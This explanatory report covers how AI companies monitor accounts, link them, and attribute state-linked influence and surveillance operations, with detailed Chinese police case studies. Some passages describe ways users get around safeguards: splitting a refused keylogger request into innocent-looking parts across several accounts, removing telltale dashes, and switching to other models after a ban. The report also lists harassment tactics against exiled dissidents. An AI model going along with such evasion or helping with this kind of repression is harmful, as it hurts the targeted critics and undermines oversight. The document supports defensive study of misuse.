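# How AI companies detect and report state misuse of chatbots for repression and covert influence

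## How account-level monitoring works and how the reports began

The American companies OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, forbid the use of their models for covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. Both also limit the use of their models for tracking or profiling people without consent. Each company has investigators who look for accounts that break these rules, close them, and describe some of the cases in published threat reports. OpenAI published its first report in February 2024, and Anthropic followed in March 2025. Many of the cases involve state-linked users, meaning people who work for a government or a body it runs, or whose work closely follows its aims. Some involve transnational repression, which is a government's surveillance, harassment or intimidation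 of critics who live abroad.

Account-level monitoring means judging a user, or a group of linked users, by the pattern of many requests over time. It can reveal misuse that refusals miss, because a model's decision to refuse a request depends on what that request contains. Suppose a user pastes in a social media post and asks for a translation. Students, journalists and relatives routinely ask for the same thing, so the model has no reason to refuse. Now suppose this user has asked for a thousand such translations in two months, every post comes from one of forty named dissidents, and each translation goes into a police template with fields for a case number and a threat level. A bare request to translate the thousandth post looks as harmless as the first did, so the harm can be found only by looking at the whole series.

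Refusal still matters. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit the Japanese prime minister. But the same person also asked it to do ordinary office work, editing status reports on a wider set of covert operations.

In its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI wrote that a meaningful share of the abuse it finds falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. It therefore looks at "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". In one criminal case from the report, a Russian-speaking malware developer asked for a program that records keystrokes, and ChatGPT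 refused. The developer then asked for components that each have lawful uses: code that reads the login details stored in a browser, code that converts one file format to another, and code that pads a program with junk instructions. But the developer used a few accounts to return to the same code in conversation after conversation. This pattern exposed the developer because it suggested a product under development rather than someone trying things out.

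Even a complete account history may not reveal misuse. OpenAI closed a cluster of Korean-language accounts that each seemed to have one narrow job. One converted browser extensions for Apple's app store, and another configured private network servers. Someone who read only one of these histories might have taken the user for a software developer. But the accounts were active during the same narrow time windows, and together their work related to most parts of a hacking campaign.

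### Automatic flags and the base rate

Monitoring begins with software, since no staff could read all the traffic. In its early years, OpenAI instead reviewed developers' applications before they went live. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records that developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022. In November, OpenAI stopped asking them to register their uses and said it would look for violations by a mix of automated and manual methods. ChatGPT opened to the public three weeks later. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, a Safeguards Team does the monitoring and may warn a user, slow the account down, suspend it or close it. Anthropic also runs filters that block some outputs immediately, and it tells users that a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

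Companies do not disclose the exact rules and thresholds behind the flags. The security news site Dark Reading asked OpenAI exactly what it does to disrupt malicious users, but had received no reply when it published *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Some of this secrecy is reasonable because operators adapt to what they learn. For example, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes after months of online discussion of them as a sign of machine-written text.

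Some arithmetic shows how little a flag can establish by itself. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company. Take a service with 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 work for state operations, and a detector that flags 99% of those operators and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. This would be a very good detector. It catches 990 of the 1,000 operators. It also flags 0.1% of the other 999,999,000 users, which makes about 1 million people who have done nothing wrong. The chance that a flagged user is an operator is then

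990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each flag would need roughly 167,000 hours for the pile, more than eighty years of full-time work.

Fixing this by tuning the detector is hard. For half of the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million while the detector still caught 99% of the operators. Narrowing the pool of accounts is easier. If an outside tip cuts the search to 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to operators, the same detector flags 99 operators and about 10 innocent users, so about nine in ten flags are right.

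Linking accounts has a similar effect. In a simple example, the billion users are sorted into groups of ten that share a trait, such as a payment card or an internet address, and the 1,000 operators fill 100 groups of their own. If an investigator opens a case only when at least three accounts in a group are flagged, chance alone would produce about 12 false cases among 100 million groups, compared with 100 true ones. This assumes that false flags are independent of each other, which they aren't. Ten translators at one agency do the same work, so whatever makes the software flag one of them will tend to make it flag the rest. A person therefore has to examine the group to work out what it is for.

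### From a flag to a ban

Many leads come from outside the company. In the Korean-language case, traces in OpenAI's records overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. In a Chinese-language case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that other researchers said had also sent phishing messages. OpenAI and Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, have exchanged information on scam networks that led to further investigations. One lead in a scam case came by luck, because an OpenAI investigator's number was on a long list of phone numbers the scammers were texting.

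Anthropic has also built tools that let analysts survey usage without reading everyone's conversations. The first, Clio, was introduced in December 2024. A model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model then describes each cluster for analysts to browse, leaving out details that identify people. Anthropic said at the time that Clio had helped it find a network of automated accounts writing search-engine spam from similar prompts, although no single conversation broke its rules. A later method, hierarchical summarization, summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes those summaries, so that a reviewer can recognize when a long series of unremarkable actions amounts to, for example, a click farm. A suspicious cluster is only a lead, however, and the base-rate problem applies to it as it does to any other flag.

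People take over from there. *Event Replay* (2025), OpenAI's transcript of a public discussion held that October, describes a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine the company's own technology with traditional investigative methods. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, earlier worked on threat intelligence at Meta. Much of his account concerns how quickly clues stop being useful. For a few months around the end of 2023, searching social media for the phrase "as an AI language model" was a good way to find fake accounts, but the search stopped working after the phrase became a joke. Hiding one clue can also create another. Operators who delete long dashes without replacing them leave garbled sentences, which investigators can look for.

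After finding one account, investigators look for others connected to it. The links may be technical, such as a shared registration address or shared servers, or behavioural, such as the same working hours, the same code, or the same posts appearing on the same social media accounts. Technical links are stronger evidence, and OpenAI distinguishes between the two. In October 2025, it described a small network that had used ChatGPT to write posts about the South China Sea. The network's social media accounts resembled Spamouflage, a long-running influence operation from China that Nimmo had named in 2019. OpenAI reported the resemblance, said it had found no technical link, and did not merge the cases.

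The next step is attribution, a judgement of who is behind a set of accounts, with a stated level of confidence. OpenAI called the South China Sea network "potentially affiliated" with an operation originating from China. It was more cautious about the Korean-language cluster. The language, working hours and themes fitted what other researchers believe about North Korean hackers, but OpenAI said it could not make the attribution independently. According to Nimmo, it is always a mistake to infer that a government runs an operation because the operation is useful to it. His example is "Stop News", an operation that praised Russia's role in Africa, attacked Ukraine and closely matched the Kremlin's priorities. Its operators also used ChatGPT to advertise unlicensed online gambling and small firms in north-western Russia. A government propaganda unit would have little reason to do that, but a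 marketing company with several clients might, so OpenAI concluded that the activity looked commercial. The client who paid for the political content remains unknown.

Investigators used to treat technical sophistication as a sign of a state, because few others were capable of it. In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says this no longer works for cyber operations, since lone operators with AI models now sustain campaigns that would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic gives each actor it tracks a GTG (Generative Threat Group) number, so it can follow the actor without having settled who it is. For GTG-20006, a hacking operation against Ukrainian and European targets, Anthropic based its attribution on the operator's language, methods and choice of targets, and on agreement with public reporting about a Russian espionage group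 that the industry calls Midnight Blizzard.

A ban takes effect quickly, but only on the company's own service. Philstar, a Philippine news site, independently found part of the South China Sea network on X, and that part kept posting after OpenAI had closed the ChatGPT accounts. Companies therefore also share indicators, such as web domains, account names and addresses, that help other companies recognise the same actor. An operation that OpenAI called "A2Z" shows the benefit. OpenAI banned it in mid-2024, and its social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks before resuming with text that no longer came from OpenAI's models. Some months later, Anthropic published a case of its own, and OpenAI recognised the actor from the details. By then Anthropic had also banned the operators, and Nimmo said that OpenAI could not see where they had gone next.

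Each case should make the next one easier for the company to find. Nimmo described the routine as banning the actors, sharing information, exposing them publicly, adjusting detection teams' work to look for whatever was new, and using the lesson to train the model. Anthropic describes much the same sequence for its September 2026 cases and adds that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Publication also helps outsiders, since journalists and rival companies can compare a report with what they have seen themselves. A later section covers how far they can check it.

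### What the rules forbid

A company usually bans an account for violating its usage policy, which sets rules on what its models may do for customers. Both companies revised their policies in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's policy is the more detailed on surveillance. Users may not track a person's location, movements, online activity, communications or associations without consent, whether live or through stored data. They may not unmask anonymous people or compile dossiers in order to harass, intimidate or surveil them. They may not pick out content to censor on behalf of a government, or have Claude suggest whom the police should investigate, charge or arrest. Anthropic also forbids building or improving tools for these purposes. That clause matters for the cases in this report because a programmer who asks for help with surveillance software may never name a target. Consent-based tracking,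 content moderation, journalism and legal research by police and courts remain allowed, as long as nobody uses them for a forbidden purpose.

On influence operations, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive campaigns, in force since November 12. It bars fake personas and news outlets, hidden sponsorship of political messages, and networks of supposedly independent sites that conceal a common source. It covers commercial as well as political deception. Anthropic says the old policy already prohibited fake-account networks and fabricated news sites, but spread the restrictions across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* compared the two texts and found that the new one forbids planting misleading sources for search engines or AI answers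 to draw on, while the 2025 version mentioned neither. The same article traces the section to cases in Anthropic's September report, including about 70 sites that posed as independent local news outlets. The sites all led back to an advertising agency in France, and the network had published at least 8,913 articles in around 20 languages.

Misuse cases had already shaped Anthropic's policy in September 2025, when the company added a section on hacking and cited the misuse described in its first threat report (*Usage Policy update*, 2025). Some of the 2026 changes tightened the rules, but others loosened them. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, Anthropic dropped its blanket ban on personalised voter targeting and now prohibits only deceptive targeting and the misuse of personal data. It also removed automated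 publishing from the list of high-risk uses that require human review. Honest campaigns and influence operations can both send tailored messages in ten languages, so Anthropic's investigators now have to show deception rather than rely on the targeting alone.

OpenAI's policy, in force since November 20, is shorter and uses broader terms. It forbids attempts to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorization, and bans social scoring and real-time biometric identification in public places. For influence operations, it relies on bans on deceit, impersonation, election interference and political campaigning. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines political campaigning as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure, so the ban applies even when the messages are openly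 signed.

OpenAI prohibits anyone from using its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes without its review and approval. This makes investigations simpler, because investigators only have to establish that a user is, for example, an officer of a foreign security service using ChatGPT for work, and do not have to show harm. OpenAI relied on a rule of this kind in October 2025, when it said that accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies had violated its policies on national security uses. Both companies can agree different terms with government customers, within limits. OpenAI, for example, refuses to support mass domestic surveillance.

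Some rules make monitoring harder to evade. Anthropic forbids users to coordinate malicious activity across several accounts, open a new account after a ban, lend an account to someone it has banned, or use Claude from a country where it does not offer the service. Violations of these rules are often easier to prove than a deceptive purpose. A company that recognises a banned operator can close the new account at once, without waiting for more evidence of misuse.

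### The reports since 2024

The first report, in February 2024, dealt with hackers. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five groups they linked to governments: two Chinese, one Iranian, one North Korean and one Russian. The groups had mostly used the models for routine tasks such as looking up public information, translating and fixing code.

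In May 2024, OpenAI reported that five influence operations had used its models. Spamouflage, from China, used them to debug code, research social media and write posts in several languages. A newly found Russian operation, which OpenAI named "Bad Grammar", wrote political comments for the messaging service Telegram. Doppelganger, also Russian, commented on X and 9GAG in five European languages. The International Union of Virtual Media, an Iranian entity, wrote and translated articles for its website. Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv, ran the fifth operation, "Zero Zeno". Dark Reading's headline called all five state-backed, a label that fits Stoic poorly because a private firm can run such a campaign for any paying client. Meta had also removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts that it associated with Stoic, so both companies had found the same operation, OpenAI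 where the posts were written and Meta where they were distributed.

By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since it began reporting them. That total includes scams and ordinary cybercrime as well as state-linked work. It covers only the networks OpenAI found and chose to publish, so it doesn't show how many exist. That month's report included a section on users apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, some of whom had asked for help with proposals for monitoring systems. OpenAI thought these users appeared to be acting individually, and it saw no sign that an institution had adopted ChatGPT on a large scale.

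Anthropic published reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described a suspected state-sponsored hacking campaign in which AI did much of the work autonomously. Anthropic's September 2026 report is far longer. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas of harm, including influence operations and surveillance. The actors include state propaganda institutions and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, so readers cannot infer from them how common any kind of abuse is.

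OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, marked two years of the company's reports. In it, OpenAI observed that operators seldom use only one platform and may use different AI models at different points in their work. A narrower disclosure later that year covered two influence operations, one originating in Russia and the other in Iran, according to Business Today.

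### The Breakout Scale

Investigators who find an influence operation also need to say whether anyone noticed it. OpenAI rates this on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo devised the scale before he joined the company, and the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, published it in 2020. Its six categories describe how far an operation's material spreads beyond where the operators posted it.

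1. The material stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without escaping the first community on any of them. OpenAI put the South China Sea network here. Most of its posts drew little or no response, and often the only replies came from other accounts in the network.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms. OpenAI placed "Stop News" here in October 2024 and later withdrew the rating.
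4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it. OpenAI gave this rating in 2026 to "Dark Clark", a Russia-origin operation aimed at Latin America. It is the highest OpenAI has given to any campaign it has disrupted.
6. It provokes a policy response or some other concrete action, such as violence.

None of the five operations of May 2024 rose above Category 2, and for a long time the low ratings were the most reassuring part of the reports. The change to the "Stop News" rating shows how much the ratings depend on evidence from outside the company. OpenAI first chose Category 3 mainly because several British websites appeared to have entered "information partnerships" with the operation. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional: the operators had exploited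 technical flaws to add material to the sites without their administrators' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered the rating to Category 2. The audience figures are consistent with the lower rating. The operation's main African account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts appeared to have gathered more than four reposts. Its most successful TikTok or YouTube video had 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that other people had shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

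The scale measures spread, which is a reasonable stand-in for the harm of propaganda, though it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. It does not work for surveillance, because a dossier on an exile may cause harm even if it reaches only one police officer.

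## Chinese police reports and surveillance proposals written with ChatGPT

The longest case study in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concerns a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI linked it to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, without naming an agency or giving a level of confidence. The user mostly asked the model to polish periodic status reports on "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party at home and abroad. Lyngaas's CNN article *OpenAI uncovers global Chinese intimidation operation through one official’s use of ChatGPT* likened this to keeping a diary. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that OpenAI had evidence of only one account at the agency. Most of what the case adds to public knowledge therefore comes from text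 that one person chose to paste into ChatGPT.

### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

In mid-October 2025, the user asked for more than editing. Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's first female prime minister, had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user wanted ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit her, and proposed six lines of attack:

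- posting negative comments about her and amplifying them;
- criticising her stance on immigration, partly through fake email accounts of supposed foreign residents who would complain to Japanese politicians;
- creating online pressure over the cost of living, with fake accounts and with local internet users whom the operators would co-opt;
- accusing her of far-right leanings;
- stirring up anger about American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China;
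- spreading favourable comments about conditions in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user stopped sending requests until the end of October, when they asked it to polish a status report. The report covered the first five lines of attack and left out Inner Mongolia. It also included details of a campaign already under way, such as a claim that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support and launched a set of hashtags. OpenAI concluded that the operation had gone ahead without its model. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), OpenAI thought the operators had probably used Chinese models running on their own machines.

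OpenAI mentions no refusal of the editing requests, though each looked suspicious even on its own because the pasted text described fake accounts and harassment. The model seems to have refused to plan the campaign but agreed to edit a report about it. Allowing the edits probably did little harm, since better prose adds little to an influence operation, and it gave investigators a great deal to read. In a log of refusals, the mid-October exchange would have counted as a success. The account was still open about two weeks later, when the user returned with the follow-up report, so OpenAI could learn that the refusal had not stopped the campaign. OpenAI does not say when it banned the account or whether its investigators were already watching it in October.

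The investigators searched for the hashtags. One, which translates as "right-wing symbiont", had appeared in small quantities since late October on X, the blogging service Blogspot and Pixiv, a Japanese online community for artists. The posts carried memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October and labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. None of this material appeared to come from OpenAI's models. In November a second version of the hashtag spread, with the same meaning in more natural Japanese. A YouTube channel used both versions under different copies of the same video, so OpenAI judged that the same operators had corrected their phrasing.

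This match is the best evidence that the user had inside knowledge. An outsider could hardly have learned the hashtag from public discussion, because there was almost none. By 28 November, no copy of that video on the YouTube channel had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Posts on X and Pixiv typically drew no reaction.

Those figures also show how badly the campaign did, although they probably don't cover all of it. The user recorded that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within the first few days. If that is right, those companies obstructed the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

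### The programme in the status reports

By the user's account, the Takaichi campaign was a small part of a much larger effort. According to one report that the user asked ChatGPT to help draft, 300 operators in the user's province worked on influence operations on Chinese and foreign platforms. Other reports mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI inferred from this that the effort had at least hundreds of staff across China. The national total could be far higher, since China has around thirty provincial-level regions, but the published evidence doesn't show how large the other teams are or how many provinces have one.

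The user described millions of posts on Chinese networks and tens of thousands on foreign ones, from thousands of accounts. Many of these accounts were fake or run under the operation's direction. The foreign posts went to more than 300 platforms.

The reports also referred to over 100 tactics, sorted by theme. Some are standard for influence operations, such as flooding a critical conversation with irrelevant posts. Many others target individuals. Operators were to troll a dissident's posts, attack their mental health, pressure their relatives, break into livestreams, stoke quarrels among exiles, and file false complaints to get accounts closed. Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, told reporters that the work was "industrialized", according to Axios.

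Some of the pressure happened offline. In China, police officers might make false accusations about a suspect to an employer or landlord. In one case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, then circulated photos of them online as if the posters were authentic. The user also described the arrest and interrogation of a young woman whom police suspected of writing a pro-Taiwan tweet. A propaganda unit could not do these things alone because they require police powers, and the user repeatedly stressed the importance of combining online and offline work.

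Throughout the reports, the user mentioned AI as an office tool for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing content and internal paperwork. According to one monthly report, teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download them and run them on their own computers, where the developer cannot see how they are used. OpenAI could not confirm the experiments. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who now teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lyngaas that the competition between the United States and China extends to how China's government runs its surveillance and information apparatus from day to day. The case supports his point, though it contains much more about the staff and their methods than about what AI added.

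### Which claims OpenAI could match

OpenAI compared the user's claims with publicly available information online. Some matches were stronger than others, but press coverage tended to treat them alike.

The user wrote that operators had built a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" to publish sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents. Those exact words form the logo of Revealscum, a website that OpenAI had exposed in May 2024 as part of Spamouflage. The match therefore connects the user's reports to a network that Meta had attributed in August 2023 to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. It is weaker evidence of inside knowledge than the hashtag, because by 2025 the website had been public for more than a year.

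A second link is an X account that posted five tweets with the hashtag against Takaichi on 19 November 2025. Its only earlier activity was a burst of nine replies in January, all to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as Teacher Li. Li had quoted a study by the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the replies insulted both and accused them of spying. The user had separately described efforts against Li and the group. The shared account suggests that the same operators targeted a foreign head of government and exiled critics, but it is weak evidence of a nationwide programme.

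The faked death is better documented than most of the harassment. According to the user, operators wrote an obituary for the dissident Jie Lijian, made pictures of a gravestone and posted both in bulk. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported in October 2023 that such material had spread that August. OpenAI then found an X account named "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had tweeted an obituary on 24 August 2023. This evidence confirms that the hoax took place, but OpenAI said it could not attribute the X account to any specific operation.

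According to the user, operators also targeted Hui Bo, another critic on X. They posted abuse under his tweets, provoked him into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also created dozens of lookalike accounts so that people who searched for him would find a fake. On 29 November 2025 OpenAI found a restriction notice on Hui's account and many imitations in the search results. These findings fit the user's description, but only X could confirm whether false complaints caused the restriction. The user also claimed that operators had set up impostor accounts on Bluesky, a rival of X, in case dissidents moved there. OpenAI found five Bluesky accounts in Hui's name, all dating from 5 December 2024, and smaller batches in the names of Teacher Li and Cai Xia, a former professor at the Communist Party's Central Party School.

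OpenAI also found posts that closely resembled a smear the user described, which always placed three dissidents together in the same invented sex scandal. The posts seem to have begun around mid-2023, and they had spread across blogs, Reddit, YouTube and several other sites.

Some of the most alarming claims rest on the user's word alone. The user wrote that Chinese operators had posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. OpenAI could not identify the dissident. The evidence for a second episode is less direct, because the user was quoting a security official, who said operators had forged documents from a US county court and presented them to a social media platform to get a critic's account removed. The official said the operators had not completed the attempt, but that it showed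 potential. No outside evidence confirms either episode, the figure of 300 operators, or the arrest of the young woman.

Staff have reasons to exaggerate in reports to their superiors, which lowers confidence in the claims of success. But the user's tactics closely resemble those the US Department of Justice alleged in 2023, when it accused Chinese police officers of running a campaign against dissidents living abroad. The alleged tactics included creating fake social media accounts, breaking into livestreams, approaching sympathetic influencers and publishing a dissident's personal details. China rejects the whole account. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning told a news conference that she saw no basis for the accusation, according to a Bloomberg story that The Edge Singapore republished.

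### How far the posts travelled

The clearest measure of reach comes from an update in which the user recorded that their unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. By the user's count, fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received over 300 shares or comments. OpenAI did not count the posts itself, but there is little reason to think the user invented a figure that reflects poorly on their own unit.

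Reach is as poor a measure of harassment as it is of surveillance, though. According to the user, operators sent terrorist images by direct message to the owner of one pro-Taiwan X account. The status reports claimed that some targets had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely. OpenAI wrote that readers should not take these claims lightly, but it also checked three of the targets and found that Teacher Li, Hui Bo and the pro-Taiwan account were all still active on 30 November 2025. OpenAI rated the three other influence operations in the same publication on the Breakout Scale but did not rate this one.

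### Proposals for surveillance systems

Other users in China asked ChatGPT for help with systems to find critics. The earliest published case is in OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (February 2025), which describes a cluster of accounts, likely of Chinese origin, whose operators wrote in Chinese, worked during mainland Chinese office hours and typed their requests by hand. They were promoting the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". Their sales text described software that collects posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and picks out conversations on Chinese political topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The results would go to the Chinese authorities.

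The operators used ChatGPT to write detailed product descriptions and to proofread claims that their findings had already gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also used it to read and translate screenshots, including announcements of protests for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from the Xinjiang region of north-western China. One operator used it to debug and modify code that appeared to run the monitoring tool.

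The tool did not depend on ChatGPT to operate. The model most often listed in its code for analysing posts and generating text was a small version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI saw no sign of the tool running on its own models and did not know whether anyone had deployed the code elsewhere. Metz (2025) wrote in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, in The New York Times, that a Chinese security operation "had built" the tool, which goes further than OpenAI's wording. There was code to debug, so someone was writing the software, but the only evidence that it worked and had official customers is the operators' own publicity. OpenAI banned the accounts because its policies forbade communications surveillance and the unauthorised monitoring of individuals, including on behalf of governments (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*,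 2025), so it did not have to prove who the customer was.

By October 2025 OpenAI had more examples, and these were further from working software. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", which the user said was for a government client. The probe would scan six large Western platforms for what the user described as extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another user, likely connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". This system would compare transport bookings with police records to give the police early warning of travel by people classed as "Uyghur-related and high-risk". The proposal did not define this category further.

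That gap matters more than the technology. Matching passenger lists against a police database is an old technique that needs no language model. The harm depends on who is in the database, and the loose label "Uyghur-related" could apply to someone because of their ethnicity, family or friends.

OpenAI mentions no refusal in either case, so ChatGPT presumably wrote at least part of both documents. Neither user asked it to build the system or do any monitoring. OpenAI could not tell whether a Chinese government body had used either tool, and it did not know what technology the Uyghur proposal would have relied on. The proposal shows that somebody wanted to sell the system or have it approved, but it may have gone no further.

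One user in the same group asked ChatGPT to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked for the names of the people behind a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which included neither the funding sources nor the names. In these two cases, the limits of the model's knowledge protected the targets at least as much as any rule did. A third user asked for daily summaries of news relevant to China, including news about the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the Dalai Lama's birthday. This request was suspicious only because of who appeared to be making it, since any news desk might ask for the same summaries.

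In the most recent case, from June 2026, OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of accounts, likely of Chinese origin, that mainly produced short comments and political cartoons about American technology policy and tariffs. The users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump, with no imagery of China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They also asked for bulk comments harassing Chinese dissidents. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

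This cluster asked ChatGPT to propose a concept for a system to monitor online opinion. The system was to automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis, keep logs and send risk notifications. ChatGPT answered with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect the posts. The answer was limited, as OpenAI says, but such a system does need data storage and management, and a user can look elsewhere for advice on collecting posts. OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone built the system.

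The attribution is also less firm than for the "cyber special operations" account. The users' vocabulary was consistent with China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. They asked for assessments of the risk to public opinion from protests, petitions, police incidents and crowd movements in Shanghai. The public side of the operation drew almost no attention, and OpenAI rated it Category 1, the lowest on the Breakout Scale.

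OpenAI judged that the same network on X had also spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. The accounts that spread these claims repeatedly amplified the "Tech and Tariffs" accounts, and accounts from both groups once quoted the same tweet within a few hours. OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the claims. The inference that the two groups were connected is reasonable, but OpenAI was investigating a campaign against itself, which makes outside confirmation more valuable than usual.

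Across these cases, ChatGPT's contribution ranged from working on code to giving general advice, and none of the published evidence shows a finished system in official use. This is mostly because OpenAI can see users draft a proposal on its service, but the decision to buy the system, and the work of building and running it, would happen elsewhere.

### After the refusal and the ban

Attacks on Takaichi continued into Japan's general election of 8 February 2026, which she won by a landslide. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, identified a network of more than 330 fake accounts active between December 2025 and February 2026. One of the network's six clusters portrayed Takaichi as corrupt and militaristic. That cluster had 35 X accounts and nine channels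 on Tumblr, a blogging platform, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. FDD judged the network very likely Chinese because its messages followed Beijing's, its methods resembled Spamouflage's, several accounts were based in Hong Kong or connected through X's app for China, and activity peaked during Chinese business hours. Most of the accounts drew little engagement.

Asia Business Daily's *Over 400 China-Linked Accounts Conducted Online Operations Criticizing Takaichi During Japan's Election* reports that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found about 400 accounts, which had limited impact. Another Asia Business Daily article cites a report by the Yomiuri Shimbun, also a Japanese newspaper, on about 3,000 accounts created between 19 and 24 January. A thousand of them posted attacks on Takaichi, and the rest shared those posts. The three counts come from different investigations and may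 overlap.

The later attacks show that somebody still wanted to damage Takaichi and had the accounts to try. Nobody has shown that the people behind these accounts belonged to the unit in OpenAI's case, so the attacks are not evidence of how that unit responded to losing ChatGPT.

The evidence on Spamouflage is more direct, because OpenAI had tied the user's reports to that network. In April 2026, two months after OpenAI published the case, DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) found the network attacking candidates in the Tibetan government-in-exile's elections. DFRLab, a research group that studies online manipulation, assessed with high confidence that the operation was also running on Meta's platforms. The most common theme there was that the re-elected leader, Penpa Tsering, was corrupt and power-hungry. Another was that the vote had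 been rigged, a claim that drew on real controversies inside the exile community.

One ban was unlikely to change this. The banned user was one person in a province that they said had 300 operators. They mainly used ChatGPT to improve the wording of reports, so closing the account took away help with editing. The content that OpenAI traced across the internet did not appear to come from its models. The refusal in October may have delayed the planners, but the hashtags were online before the end of the month.

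Exposing the unit's activity was more useful than banning it from ChatGPT. X now has a specific reason to examine the complaints against Hui Bo, and any platform that receives a US court order about a Chinese dissident has a reason to call the court. Exiles can recognise a visit from someone posing as an immigration official as a known method, even if the one reported case remains unproven. These benefits would exist even if the unit had kept its access to ChatGPT.

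Such exposure depends on a user being careless. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, and users there typically reach them through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. The user therefore apparently went to some trouble to put internal police reports on an American company's servers, even though, according to those reports, colleagues were running Chinese models locally. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) raises the same question about "Tech and Tariffs" and about a cluster that campaigned against American data centres and asked ChatGPT for insults aimed at Teacher Li, which it refused to write. OpenAI said it could not determine why these operators had chosen American models over Chinese ones. Convenience or better writing may explain it. An agency could remove this source of evidence by enforcing a rule that its staff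 keep official documents off foreign services.

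## Chinese security offices that wrote daily reports with Claude

In four operations that Anthropic made public in September 2026, users in China had Claude turn news articles, social media posts or group chats into dossiers on religious leaders, briefings for officials and, in one case, a list of ten citizens for the security services to "control". The police user on ChatGPT, by contrast, mostly wanted better wording for reports about other people's work.

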